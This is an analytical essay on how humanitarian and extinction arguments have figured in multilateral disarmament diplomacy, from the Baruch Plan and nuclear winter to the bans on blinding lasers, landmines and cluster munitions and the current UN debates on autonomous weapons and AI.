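# Humanitarian and extinction arguments in multilateral disarmament diplomacy: nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and AI

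## The two arguments and the forums where diplomats hear them

Multilateral disarmament diplomacy is the work governments do together, mostly through the United Nations (UN), to limit or ban weapons. Nuclear weapons have been its central subject since 1945, and nine states now have them. Governments have also negotiated over poison gas, landmines and cluster munitions. For more than a decade they have negotiated over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since 2023 diplomats at the UN have also debated advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including dangers unrelated to warfare.

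People who want governments to give up or restrict a weapon have used two arguments. The humanitarian argument is that the weapon hurts people in ways nobody should accept, and that no relief agency could cope with the results. The extinction argument is that the weapon could end humanity. Campaigners and sympathetic governments used the humanitarian argument to win treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and then the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The extinction argument is as old as the atomic bomb and has returned with AI, where the fear is a loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct.

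### Frames and the four arguments

Political scientists would call each of these appeals a frame. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, defined framing in 1993 as selecting some parts of an issue and making them prominent, so as to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality and its remedy. In disarmament, that account includes who suffers, who is responsible and what governments should do. Frames can differ while the facts stay the same. For example, a military planner may use an estimate of the dead and burned after a strike on a city to judge how strongly a threat deters, while a surgeon may use the same estimate to judge how many patients would have no hospital bed.

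The humanitarian argument against a weapon rests on the suffering its use causes people and the inability to help them. Borrie and Caughley (2013), in *Viewing Nuclear Weapons through a Humanitarian Lens*, a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, add that anyone looking at weapons this way has to examine what the weapons do, whatever their users intend or claim.

The extinction argument is that a technology should be controlled because it might end humanity or permanently ruin its future. It is the most extreme form of a broader catastrophe argument, which appeals to mass death or irreversible harm short of extinction. Most speeches that sound like extinction warnings are, on a close reading, catastrophe arguments.

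The security argument starts from what a weapon does to the safety of states. A government may want fewer missiles because they make a surprise attack more likely, or may want to keep them because they deter one. Borrie and Caughley quote the British diplomat John Duncan, who wrote in 2010 that the purpose of nuclear deterrence is to make sure nobody ever uses the weapons, and that there was "no read across from the bans on landmines or cluster munitions". Like advocates of disarmament, Duncan was claiming to prevent a catastrophe, so a warning about how terrible nuclear war would be is not enough to decide between disarmament and deterrence.

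### Five questions that tell them apart

| | Humanitarian argument | Extinction argument | Security argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | Particular people: the wounded, the bereaved, those who live where the weapon fell | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later | States and their allies |
| What counts as evidence? | Medical records, field surveys, survivors' testimony, studies of relief capacity | Models, near misses and expert judgement | Arsenals, doctrines, intelligence, past crises |
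| Who is responsible? | Whoever uses the weapon and, by extension, whoever keeps it | Anyone able to start the process, even by accident | Usually an adversary |
| Which body of law applies? | International humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought | None of its own; speakers borrow from the UN Charter, environmental law and duties to future generations | The right of self-defence and arms control treaties |
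| What remedy follows? | Prohibition, stigma, care for victims | Control over every holder of the technology | Deterrence, or limits that both sides can verify |

The humanitarian argument is much easier to support with evidence than the extinction argument. Borrie and Caughley describe how, in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, health workers and deminers gathered much of the data themselves, without needing cooperation from the armies that used the weapons. They could then compare manufacturers' claims about reliability with the unexploded munitions found in the field. Evidence for the extinction argument has to be indirect because nobody can do a field survey of an extinction, and a diplomat who dislikes the conclusion can always question the model. The difference is smaller for nuclear weapons, since nobody has attacked a city with one since 1945 and humanitarian speakers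 also rely partly on projections.

The question of law matters most for AI, because international humanitarian law governs armed conflict. It protects civilians and forbids weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering, and in 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice concluded that using nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them, would generally break it. But if a company lost control of an AI system in peacetime, humanitarian law would not cover the accident, however many people died.

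The two arguments lead to different remedies, which affects what can count as progress. A ban that the weapon's owners refuse to join can still be useful on humanitarian grounds, because it may stigmatise the weapon, making its possession or use shameful and politically damaging for states. Such a treaty is less useful to someone worried about extinction. If one arsenal or one AI project is enough to end humanity, a treaty among a hundred states that have neither reduces the danger only to the extent that their disapproval changes what the owners do.

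### Some hard cases

Real speeches are less tidy than the table. A delegate might declare that the "very survival" of humanity depends on never using nuclear weapons again, a phrase familiar from the joint statements on nuclear weapons of the 2010s, and then spend ten minutes on burn victims for whom there are no hospital beds. The victims are particular people, the evidence is medical, and only the one phrase concerns the species. A fair way to classify the speech is to remove that phrase and check whether the case for a ban still stands. Here it does, so the argument is humanitarian, with a claim about survival added to raise the stakes. If the delegate had relied on the survival claim to explain why *every* state must disarm, and offered some evidence for it, the speech would contain both arguments and should count as both.

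Famine after a nuclear war is harder to classify. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail, so people starve even in countries that were not bombed. This fits the humanitarian argument because the harm is hunger and relief agencies could not feed whole continents. But the evidence comes from climate and crop models, and a law written mainly for the conduct of warring parties is hard to apply to the deaths of farmers in a neutral country. An argument based on such a famine is best called a "catastrophe argument." It becomes an extinction argument only if the speaker adds that humanity would not recover, which is a separate claim that needs its own support, since a famine could kill billions and still leave survivors.

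Sometimes a statement's wording suggests the wrong argument. In a 2025 statement to UN delegates, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, quoted the UN Secretary-General's warning that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". This sounds like an extinction argument, but the Secretary-General's next sentence was about keeping human authority over life-and-death decisions, and the coalition cited both sentences in support of a treaty on weapons, which is the humanitarian campaign's remedy. Governments also mix the language of the two arguments. In 2010 the parties to the main nuclear treaty agreed on a sentence that expressed concern at both a "continued risk for humanity" and "catastrophic humanitarian consequences".

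### Where diplomats decide, and how

Much of disarmament diplomacy operates under the consensus rule, which means that a decision fails if any participating state objects. A state that dislikes a text can still let it pass by not objecting.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and obliges all parties to pursue disarmament. The parties hold a review conference roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document. Their rules permit a vote once all efforts to reach consensus have failed, but by custom they adopt the document only by consensus.

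The Conference on Disarmament, a standing body of 65 states in Geneva, needs consensus even for its yearly programme of work. All nine nuclear-armed states are members. Its last treaty negotiation, on nuclear testing, ended in 1996 when India blocked the result. Other governments then took the text to the UN General Assembly in New York, which adopted it by vote.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also meet in Geneva, where they agree on separate protocols for particular weapons. The CCW had 128 parties in November 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group") handles autonomous weapons.

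Borrie and Caughley think the consensus rule suits humanitarian problems especially badly, because the harm usually comes from states that see a benefit in using the weapon and can veto any limit on it. They also note that other fields of diplomacy often work without consensus. The usual defence of the rule is that states carry out only the limits they have accepted, so a limit adopted without the armed states' consent may change nothing. Both arguments are reasonable, and governments disagree about the nuclear ban largely because they differ over which is more convincing.

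In New York, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, known as the First Committee, decides by majority rather than consensus. All 193 member states belong to it, and each has one vote regardless of its military power. In a UN transcript of one session, the chair asks delegates to check their votes on an electronic board, locks the machine, reads out 169 in favour, 3 against and 2 abstentions, and declares the draft adopted, all in well under a minute. Abstentions do not count against a text. Adopted texts then go to the full Assembly for a final vote. In the 2025 session, delegates voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a text demanding human control over nuclear weapons where AI is used in their command systems. The UN meeting summary lists France, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents, any one of which could have blocked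 the text under the consensus rule.

Despite this freedom, Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states. The Assembly can, however, call a conference to write a treaty that will bind those who join. It did so for the nuclear ban in 2016, through resolution 71/258 (Considine, 2019, *Contests of legitimacy and value*). Willing governments can also set up a conference outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such conferences adopt their own rules, which commonly allow a two-thirds vote if general agreement fails, so opponents can stay away but cannot prevent a treaty.

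The Security Council's fifteen members can impose obligations on every UN member, but each of the five permanent members, the same five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, has a veto. On the subjects of this report, the Council has served mainly as a place to make speeches. Its open debates include outside speakers and need not end in a vote. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, used one that November to argue that no weapon or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the body most closely associated with the law of war.

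### One proposal in two cities

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee passed a resolution calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

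In Geneva in November 2026, the CCW parties considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed it early in the week. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". After a night of concessions, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force open. Løvold is a former anti-nuclear campaigner and plainly wanted a different result, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, in Arab News, 2026) also reports a softened agreement and two more years of discussion.

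The voting rule probably explains most of this. Halfway through the Geneva meeting, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them were CCW parties, they made up about 77 per cent of the membership, enough to carry a two-thirds vote. But governments in New York endorsed negotiations at some future date, which commits them to little, while in Geneva they had to agree to begin. Some of the 164 might have hesitated to do that under any voting rule.

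Campaigners plan around this difference. Before the 2026 meetings, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to use the First Committee in the autumn to declare support for negotiations, and then to seek a mandate at the CCW in November. It also pointed out that they had another procedural option if consensus failed.

### What it would mean for an argument to work

The loosest test is whether more governments repeat the argument in speeches. The count of 98 states in Geneva is one such measure. It shows which words have become normal, but a delegate can say them without giving anything up.

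Votes are firmer evidence because a government has to choose in public, but the totals depend heavily on the question. The First Committee voted on three texts about military AI on the same day in November 2025. A general text passed by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and one on AI in nuclear command passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The text on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in favor. The nuclear command text got 51 fewer votes than the general one, although the forum, date and voting rule were the same. Comparing vote totals therefore reveals little about an argument unless the texts also make similar requests.

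Joining a treaty is harder than voting for one, because a government accepts legal duties and usually needs its parliament's consent. Many of the 122 states that adopted the nuclear ban in July 2017 were slow to join it. About two years later, Considine counted 70 signatures and 23 ratifications; the treaty needed 50 ratifications to enter into force.

The hardest test is whether the states that hold the technology change their behaviour, which they can do without joining a treaty. Considine cites the political scientist Adam Bower, who found that China, Russia and the United States had adapted both their behaviour and their justifications for it, even though all three were outside the 1997 landmine treaty. This suggests that a ban can influence countries that reject it, but Considine doubts that the nuclear ban will work as smoothly. Landmines were an ordinary weapon that few people thought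 about before the campaign against them, so the stigma was new. Nuclear weapons already horrify people, and the NPT has recognised five states' possession of them for half a century, so more horror at the weapons would not necessarily make owning them less legitimate.

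## Warnings of human extinction in nuclear diplomacy, 1945–1996

The extinction argument came first in nuclear diplomacy. Between 1946 and 1996, governments, often including nuclear-weapon states, repeatedly declared that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation or end the human species. Their responses varied far more than their warnings. At one extreme, the United States offered to hand the whole atomic industry to an international body. At the other, the General Assembly invited its members to comment on a report.

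### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as American delegate, addressed the commission on 14 June. In the speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead", and then described the choice as "World Peace or World Destruction". But he did not expect fear to be enough, because the terror that weapons create had, he said, never stopped people from using them.

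He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, there is every sign that the US government meant the proposal seriously. The proposal's backers argued that international control would end competition for fissile materials (the uranium and plutonium that bombs need), which could wreck any disarmament agreement.

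Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to reverse the order, so that states would ban the weapons and destroy all stocks before working out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Both governments were making security arguments. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Commission approved the American plan in December by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it never took effect. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks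 closely while not necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

Both sides agreed on how terrible atomic war would be, so further eloquence on that point could not have helped much. Within a week of the speech, The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, commented that there had been "just room for one more great speech" on the horrors of the bomb, and that a close factual study was now needed as a basis for practical plans.

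### The hydrogen bomb and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Baruch's "World Destruction" was an exaggeration in 1946, when the American stockpile was about the size of a single bombing raid. The hydrogen bomb, which can be a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, made the claim more plausible. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) quotes the physicist Edward Teller, who wrote in 1947 that a war with perfected atomic weapons might "endanger the survival of man". In October 1949 Robert Oppenheimer and other official advisers urged the US government not to build the hydrogen bomb, because the danger to mankind "wholly outweighs any military advantage". Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Teller was one of the bomb's strongest advocates, so a person could evidently take the danger to humanity seriously and still want the weapon, at least if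 he expected a rival to build it too.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell took the warning to the public in a BBC broadcast, "Man's Peril", on 23 December 1954. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement by scientists would be a modest first step. He read one out in London on 9 July 1955. Ten others had signed it, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April (Spaulding, 2025, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*).

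The manifesto is a very pure example of an extinction argument. Its signatories warned of "universal death" and asked readers to think of themselves "only as members of a biological species", a passage that the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* highlights. They wrote that no expert would call the worst results certain, but that these were possible and nobody could rule them out. They wanted governments to renounce war altogether. They thought a ban on nuclear weapons would be useful as part of a general reduction of arms, but expected states at war to build hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised in peacetime.

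No government signed the manifesto and it bound nobody, but it led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War, some of them government advisers, met in private from 1957. Political leaders also took up its warning of extinction. In September 1961, while his government was enlarging its missile force, President Kennedy told the General Assembly that mankind must put an end to war, or war would put an end to mankind. Deudney (2024), a political scientist who thinks a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct, describes the great powers' overall response to nuclear weapons as "a giant spurt of rapid mobilisation".

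### What states signed in 1968 and declared in 1978

In the preamble of the NPT, governments cite the "devastation" that a nuclear war would bring to all mankind and the need to do everything possible to avert it. This shared danger was used to support unequal duties, which are set out in the treaty's articles. States without nuclear weapons took on an immediate duty never to acquire them and had to accept inspections. Article VI obliges all parties to pursue disarmament, but it requires only negotiations in good faith and sets no deadline, which left the nuclear-armed states with an open-ended duty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain accepted these terms in 1968, and France and China followed in 1992.

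Ten years later the UN General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament and adopted stronger language. In paragraph 11 of the *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly*, governments declared that mankind faced "an unprecedented threat of self-extinction" from the accumulation of weapons. They added that existing nuclear arsenals were "more than sufficient to destroy all life on earth", which nobody had shown. Paragraph 18 presents a choice between disarmament and annihilation. Governments also agreed that lasting peace could not rest on a "precarious balance of deterrence", although several of them relied on deterrence. The session adopted the document by consensus, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

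The nuclear-weapon states could accept this partly because the text, as an Assembly resolution, was not binding. Its ultimate goal, "general and complete disarmament", was so distant that no government had to plan for it, and it set no timetable for giving up nuclear weapons. It also repeatedly allowed for states' security concerns. Disarmament measures must take account of each state's need to protect its security (paragraph 19), and none may give one state an advantage over others at any stage (paragraph 29). A nuclear-armed government could cite paragraph 29 against almost any proposal it disliked.

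In paragraph 23 of the document, states do give humanitarian reasons for limiting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, but the paragraph covers only "specific conventional weapons". States concluded the CCW on that basis two years later. In 1978, then, diplomats were treating nuclear weapons as a question of survival and security and applying arguments about suffering to other weapons.

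The consensus disappeared once similar words came with a specific request. In December 1985, a UN General Assembly resolution on the non-use of nuclear weapons expressed alarm at "the threat to the survival of mankind" (UN General Assembly, 1985). It asked nuclear-weapon states to consider joining China and the Soviet Union in promising not to use the weapons first, and it asked the Conference on Disarmament to consider a binding agreement. The vote was 123 to 19, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 1986). NATO's defence plans relied on the option of using nuclear weapons first, so accepting the request would have required its members to change policy.

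### Nuclear winter at the United Nations

Until the 1980s, anyone who warned of extinction had little research to cite. The United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988) describes the research that changed this. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks identified the smoke effect behind nuclear winter. The following year Sagan and four colleagues, who coined the term, put estimates of smoke and dust into a simple climate model and found that land in the northern hemisphere might cool by as much as 25 to 30°C. In a companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

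Critics pointed out that the 1983 model left out, among other things, the moderating influence of the oceans. Later three-dimensional models gave smaller temperature falls, but these were still large enough to ruin harvests.

In December 1984 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to compile excerpts from research on the climatic effects of nuclear war. The vote was 130 to none, with 11 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's *Climatic effects of nuclear war* (1985). A year later it asked for a full study, which a financial crisis at the UN delayed. The Secretary-General appointed eleven experts, including an American, a Soviet and a Chinese scientist, and they agreed on every conclusion. They found that after a major nuclear war in summer, sunlight in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere could fall by 80 per cent or more in the first month, and average temperatures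 inland could fall by 5 to 20°C within two weeks. The blast, fire and radiation could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the indirect effects, mostly hunger, could kill billions.

The experts called long-term recovery "uncertain" but did not predict extinction. They mostly avoided the term "nuclear winter" because it did not capture the nature and complexity of what they were describing. Their argument that nuclear war would be catastrophic was much better supported than the extinction claim that governments had adopted by consensus ten years earlier.

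The resolution on the nuclear winter study, reprinted in United Nations (1989), asked very little of governments. In it, the General Assembly took note of the study, thanked the experts, commended their conclusions to all member states and invited governments to send their views by 1 September 1989. The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter* reports that the UN accepted the study without dissent and treats the political issue as resolved, which overstates the outcome. Governments could also accept the science and keep their policies. In 1985 the US Defense Department had told Congress that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence.

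The physicist Zia Mian told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the UN commissioned no further study of nuclear war for more than thirty years. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted for a new one by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that Russia, Britain and France had voted against the proposal in the First Committee, and that the United States had abstained. No state had opposed the 1984 request, but that was for a compilation of existing papers, whereas the 2024 resolution set up an independent scientific panel.

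### The International Court of Justice, 1996

In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The vote was 78 to 43 with 38 abstentions, a much narrower margin than the Assembly's warnings about survival usually received. In its advisory opinion of July 1996 the Court found that nuclear weapons have "the potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". It held that their use would generally break humanitarian law, but it could not decide whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which the survival of a state was at stake.

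The judges found that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation but left open their use for the sake of one country, which seems odd. They treated the danger to civilisation as a fact about the weapons to bear in mind when applying the law, because no rule of international law forbids endangering humanity as such. They then looked for a treaty that banned nuclear weapons completely and found none, so they turned to humanitarian law and concluded that nuclear weapons could hardly ever meet its requirements.

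In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that nuclear weapons could hardly ever be used lawfully, but it did not rule out every use. Britain had argued that a small weapon used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in an empty region, might kill few civilians. The judges noted that no state had shown that such a use could stay limited, but they did not think they had enough facts to declare every use unlawful. The law of armed conflict applies to particular acts, and a single explosion might not destroy civilisation even if a whole arsenal could. The judges also considered a state's right to defend itself, which the UN Charter recognises, and the policy of deterrence, which many states had followed for decades. They could weigh a state's legal right to survival, but humanity had no such right and was not a party to the proceedings.

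The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it with a casting vote. Three of the seven opponents argued that the Court should have declared all use of nuclear weapons unlawful. Bedjaoui himself wrote separately that it would be foolhardy to put the survival of a state above the survival of mankind without hesitation.

An advisory opinion does not bind states, but the judges agreed unanimously that governments are obliged to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring them to a conclusion. This reading of Article VI requires more than talks. The judges based the obligation on the treaty and their finding on the use of nuclear weapons mainly on humanitarian law, and they gave the threat to civilisation no legal force of its own.

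### Sears's explanation

The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why warnings of human extinction so rarely lead to proportionate action. He started from securitisation theory, in which an issue becomes a security emergency when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts that exceptional measures are justified. The thing under threat is usually a state. When it is something larger, such as humanity, scholars call the process macrosecuritisation.

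In his dissertation abstract, reproduced in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and act on it, so the great powers have to do so together. When they are rivals, each sees the technology chiefly as something the other might get first, and tries to protect the nation instead of the species.

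Sears examined ten cases. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield 2023), a memorial essay by a colleague in the field, lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the cases where the great powers came to agree that an existential threat required extraordinary action. The cases where they failed to do so include international control of atomic energy, nuclear prohibition, climate change and AI. The Baruch Plan fits the theory well, and so does the NPT, since the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

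Other cases fit the theory less well. Belfield questions whether the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons was a success, since the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while belonging to it. He also suggests that the limits on missile defence were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Nuclear winter is a doubtful success if judged by what the UN asked of its members in 1988. The theory also risks being circular. The nuclear powers accepted the "self-extinction" wording in 1978 and went on building nuclear weapons, so Sears cannot mean agreement on a text when he refers to consensus. But if consensus means agreement to act, it is nearly the same as the outcome the theory is supposed to explain.

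The 1990s are a harder test of Sears's argument. Great-power rivalry was weaker than at any other time since 1945, and the nuclear-weapon states cut their arsenals deeply, as Sears would expect. Yet none of the five gave up its weapons, and several argued before the Court that using them could be lawful, so rivalry was not their only reason for keeping the weapons.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, propose that a world of sovereign states pushes policymakers to "eternalize" nuclear dangers, or come to see nuclear weapons as something humanity can live with indefinitely. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 paper that builds on Sears, argues instead from timing. When the bomb was new and control was still feasible, people disagreed about the danger. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for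 international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their defences around the weapons. The summary also cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet did not name it among their country's biggest problems. To them it seemed a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

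### The case that fear did help

Sears's account may understate the effect of the warnings. In the three volumes of *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, the historian Lawrence Wittner argued that public fear and the movements that grew from it pushed reluctant governments into arms control and helped restrain them from using nuclear weapons. The timing offers some support for his argument, since fear was high in the years before the partial test ban of 1963 and again in the early 1980s, before the United States and the Soviet Union began to cut their arsenals.

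The test ban is weaker evidence for the extinction argument than it looks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown both leaders how close a war could come, which surely made them readier to negotiate. But much of the public campaign was about fallout, the radioactive dust that tests spread into milk and children's bones. The treaty's preamble declares the parties' wish to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". Presenting the treaty to Americans, Kennedy warned that hundreds of millions might die in a nuclear war, but he also made the essentially humanitarian appeal that even one malformed baby should concern them. The nuclear powers also gave up little, since they moved their tests underground and carried on. The comprehensive ban of 1996 came after the Cold War, when fear of annihilation had subsided, and owed more to a bargain that governments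 had struck a year earlier to make the NPT permanent.

Both superpower leaders of the late 1980s cited scientists' warnings about nuclear war. President Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no victor because it would wipe out the Earth as we know it. That November he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Its preamble mentions "devastating consequences for all mankind". Gorbachev said in 2000 that the nuclear winter research had been a great stimulus to act.

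This is the best evidence that a warning about humanity's fate influenced people who controlled the weapons, but it has limits. Gorbachev was speaking long afterwards, and he had other good reasons to want cuts, including an economy that could not sustain the arms race. Fear of annihilation had also been present, to some degree, since the 1950s, so it cannot by itself explain why the reductions came when they did. Most likely, this fear made both leaders want an agreement, and better relations allowed them to reach one. They negotiated bilaterally, with inspections that each side could trust, and kept thousands of long-range warheads for deterrence. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that efforts to protect humanity in general will succeed only if states come to see them as part of their own national security.

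## How blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions were banned on humanitarian grounds, 1995–2008

Governments concluded the CCW in 1980 and added no new protocol to it until 1995. Between 1995 and 2008 they banned three kinds of weapon on humanitarian grounds, one through a CCW protocol and two through separate treaties. In the process, campaigners developed the method they later used against nuclear weapons.

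### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people's eyes. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC. The ICRC then set out to document the eye injuries such lasers would cause, though no army was yet inflicting them on any scale. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of laser engineers, eye specialists, psychologists and lawyers. One meeting compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

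The usual appeal on behalf of civilians did not work against blinding lasers, because lasers are not indiscriminate. These weapons also would not kill, and many officials found it hard to accept any limit on the harm done to enemy soldiers in battle. In 1994 the ICRC, which had no laser victims to show, sent out an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

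Two laser weapons shifted opinion towards a ban in 1995. At an arms fair in South-East Asia, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber", which it advertised in a leaflet as able to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind a person a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products made many ministries stop believing that such weapons were decades away. In January the United States was the only government that opposed having a protocol at all. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. The Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September, three weeks before the CCW's review conference opened in Vienna.

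The parties adopted the protocol by consensus on 13 October 1995. It required very little of armies, banning the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, but not their production. It also exempts blindness caused incidentally by range-finders, targeting lasers and lasers aimed at optical equipment, because Britain and the United States feared that their soldiers might face war crimes charges for using ordinary equipment. American officials also had a security motive and spoke of a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

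During the conference the US Army cancelled its rifle laser, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its device. The protocol took effect in July 1998. According to the ICRC press release reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), this was the first time since 1868, when governments outlawed exploding bullets, that a weapon had been banned before it was deployed.

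### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Vienna conference met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but it completed only the laser protocol, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The parties resumed talks in 1996 and agreed by consensus on modest restrictions that left anti-personnel mines legal, because the heaviest users of mines would not accept stricter ones.

In October 1996 Canada hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a strategy conference in Ottawa. At its close the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. To take full part in the negotiations, a government had to endorse a declaration in favour of a complete ban. The rules also allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean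 peninsula, failed to get it and stayed out of the treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids them to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances.

Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, notes that some observers thought nobody could repeat this. Cluster munitions gave campaigners a second chance. These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, many of which fail to explode on landing, and Israel had fired enormous numbers of them into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. When the CCW parties declined that November to start negotiating a ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians. 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

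The consensus rule could also protect a ban. In 2011 the United States and other holdouts proposed a weaker protocol on cluster munitions in the CCW, and about fifty states blocked it because they thought it would make the weapons acceptable again.

### How the method worked

The campaigns began with evidence from hospitals and minefields. ICRC surgeons who operated on mine victims in Asia published their findings in medical journals, and in 1991 Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch estimated that one in 236 Cambodians had lost a limb. For cluster munitions, the most damaging study concerned the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device. Its makers put the failure rate at around 1 per cent, but Norwegian researchers and deminers who examined the remnants in the fields after the Lebanon war estimated about 10 per cent. The finding mattered because several governments, including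 Britain's, had hoped to keep models they considered reliable.

Survivors then spoke to diplomats. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost both arms and both legs to a cluster bomblet, became a spokesman for the cluster munition campaign. It was much harder for an official to tell Kapetanović that the weapon was acceptable when properly used than to dispute how often bomblets failed to explode.

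With this evidence, campaigners could shift the burden of proof onto the weapons' users. In the CCW, critics had been the ones who had to show that a weapon was unlawful or useless before its users would discuss limits. For the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), a retired British brigadier reviewed 26 conflicts and found little evidence that mines had made much military difference. In the cluster munition talks, the drafters started from a definition that covered every cluster munition and left a blank space for exceptions, so any government that wanted to keep a model had to persuade the others that it was harmless enough. Britain gave up its M85-type shells during the Dublin conference. The final text exempts only a few weapons, including some with fewer than ten heavy submunitions that can each seek out a single target.

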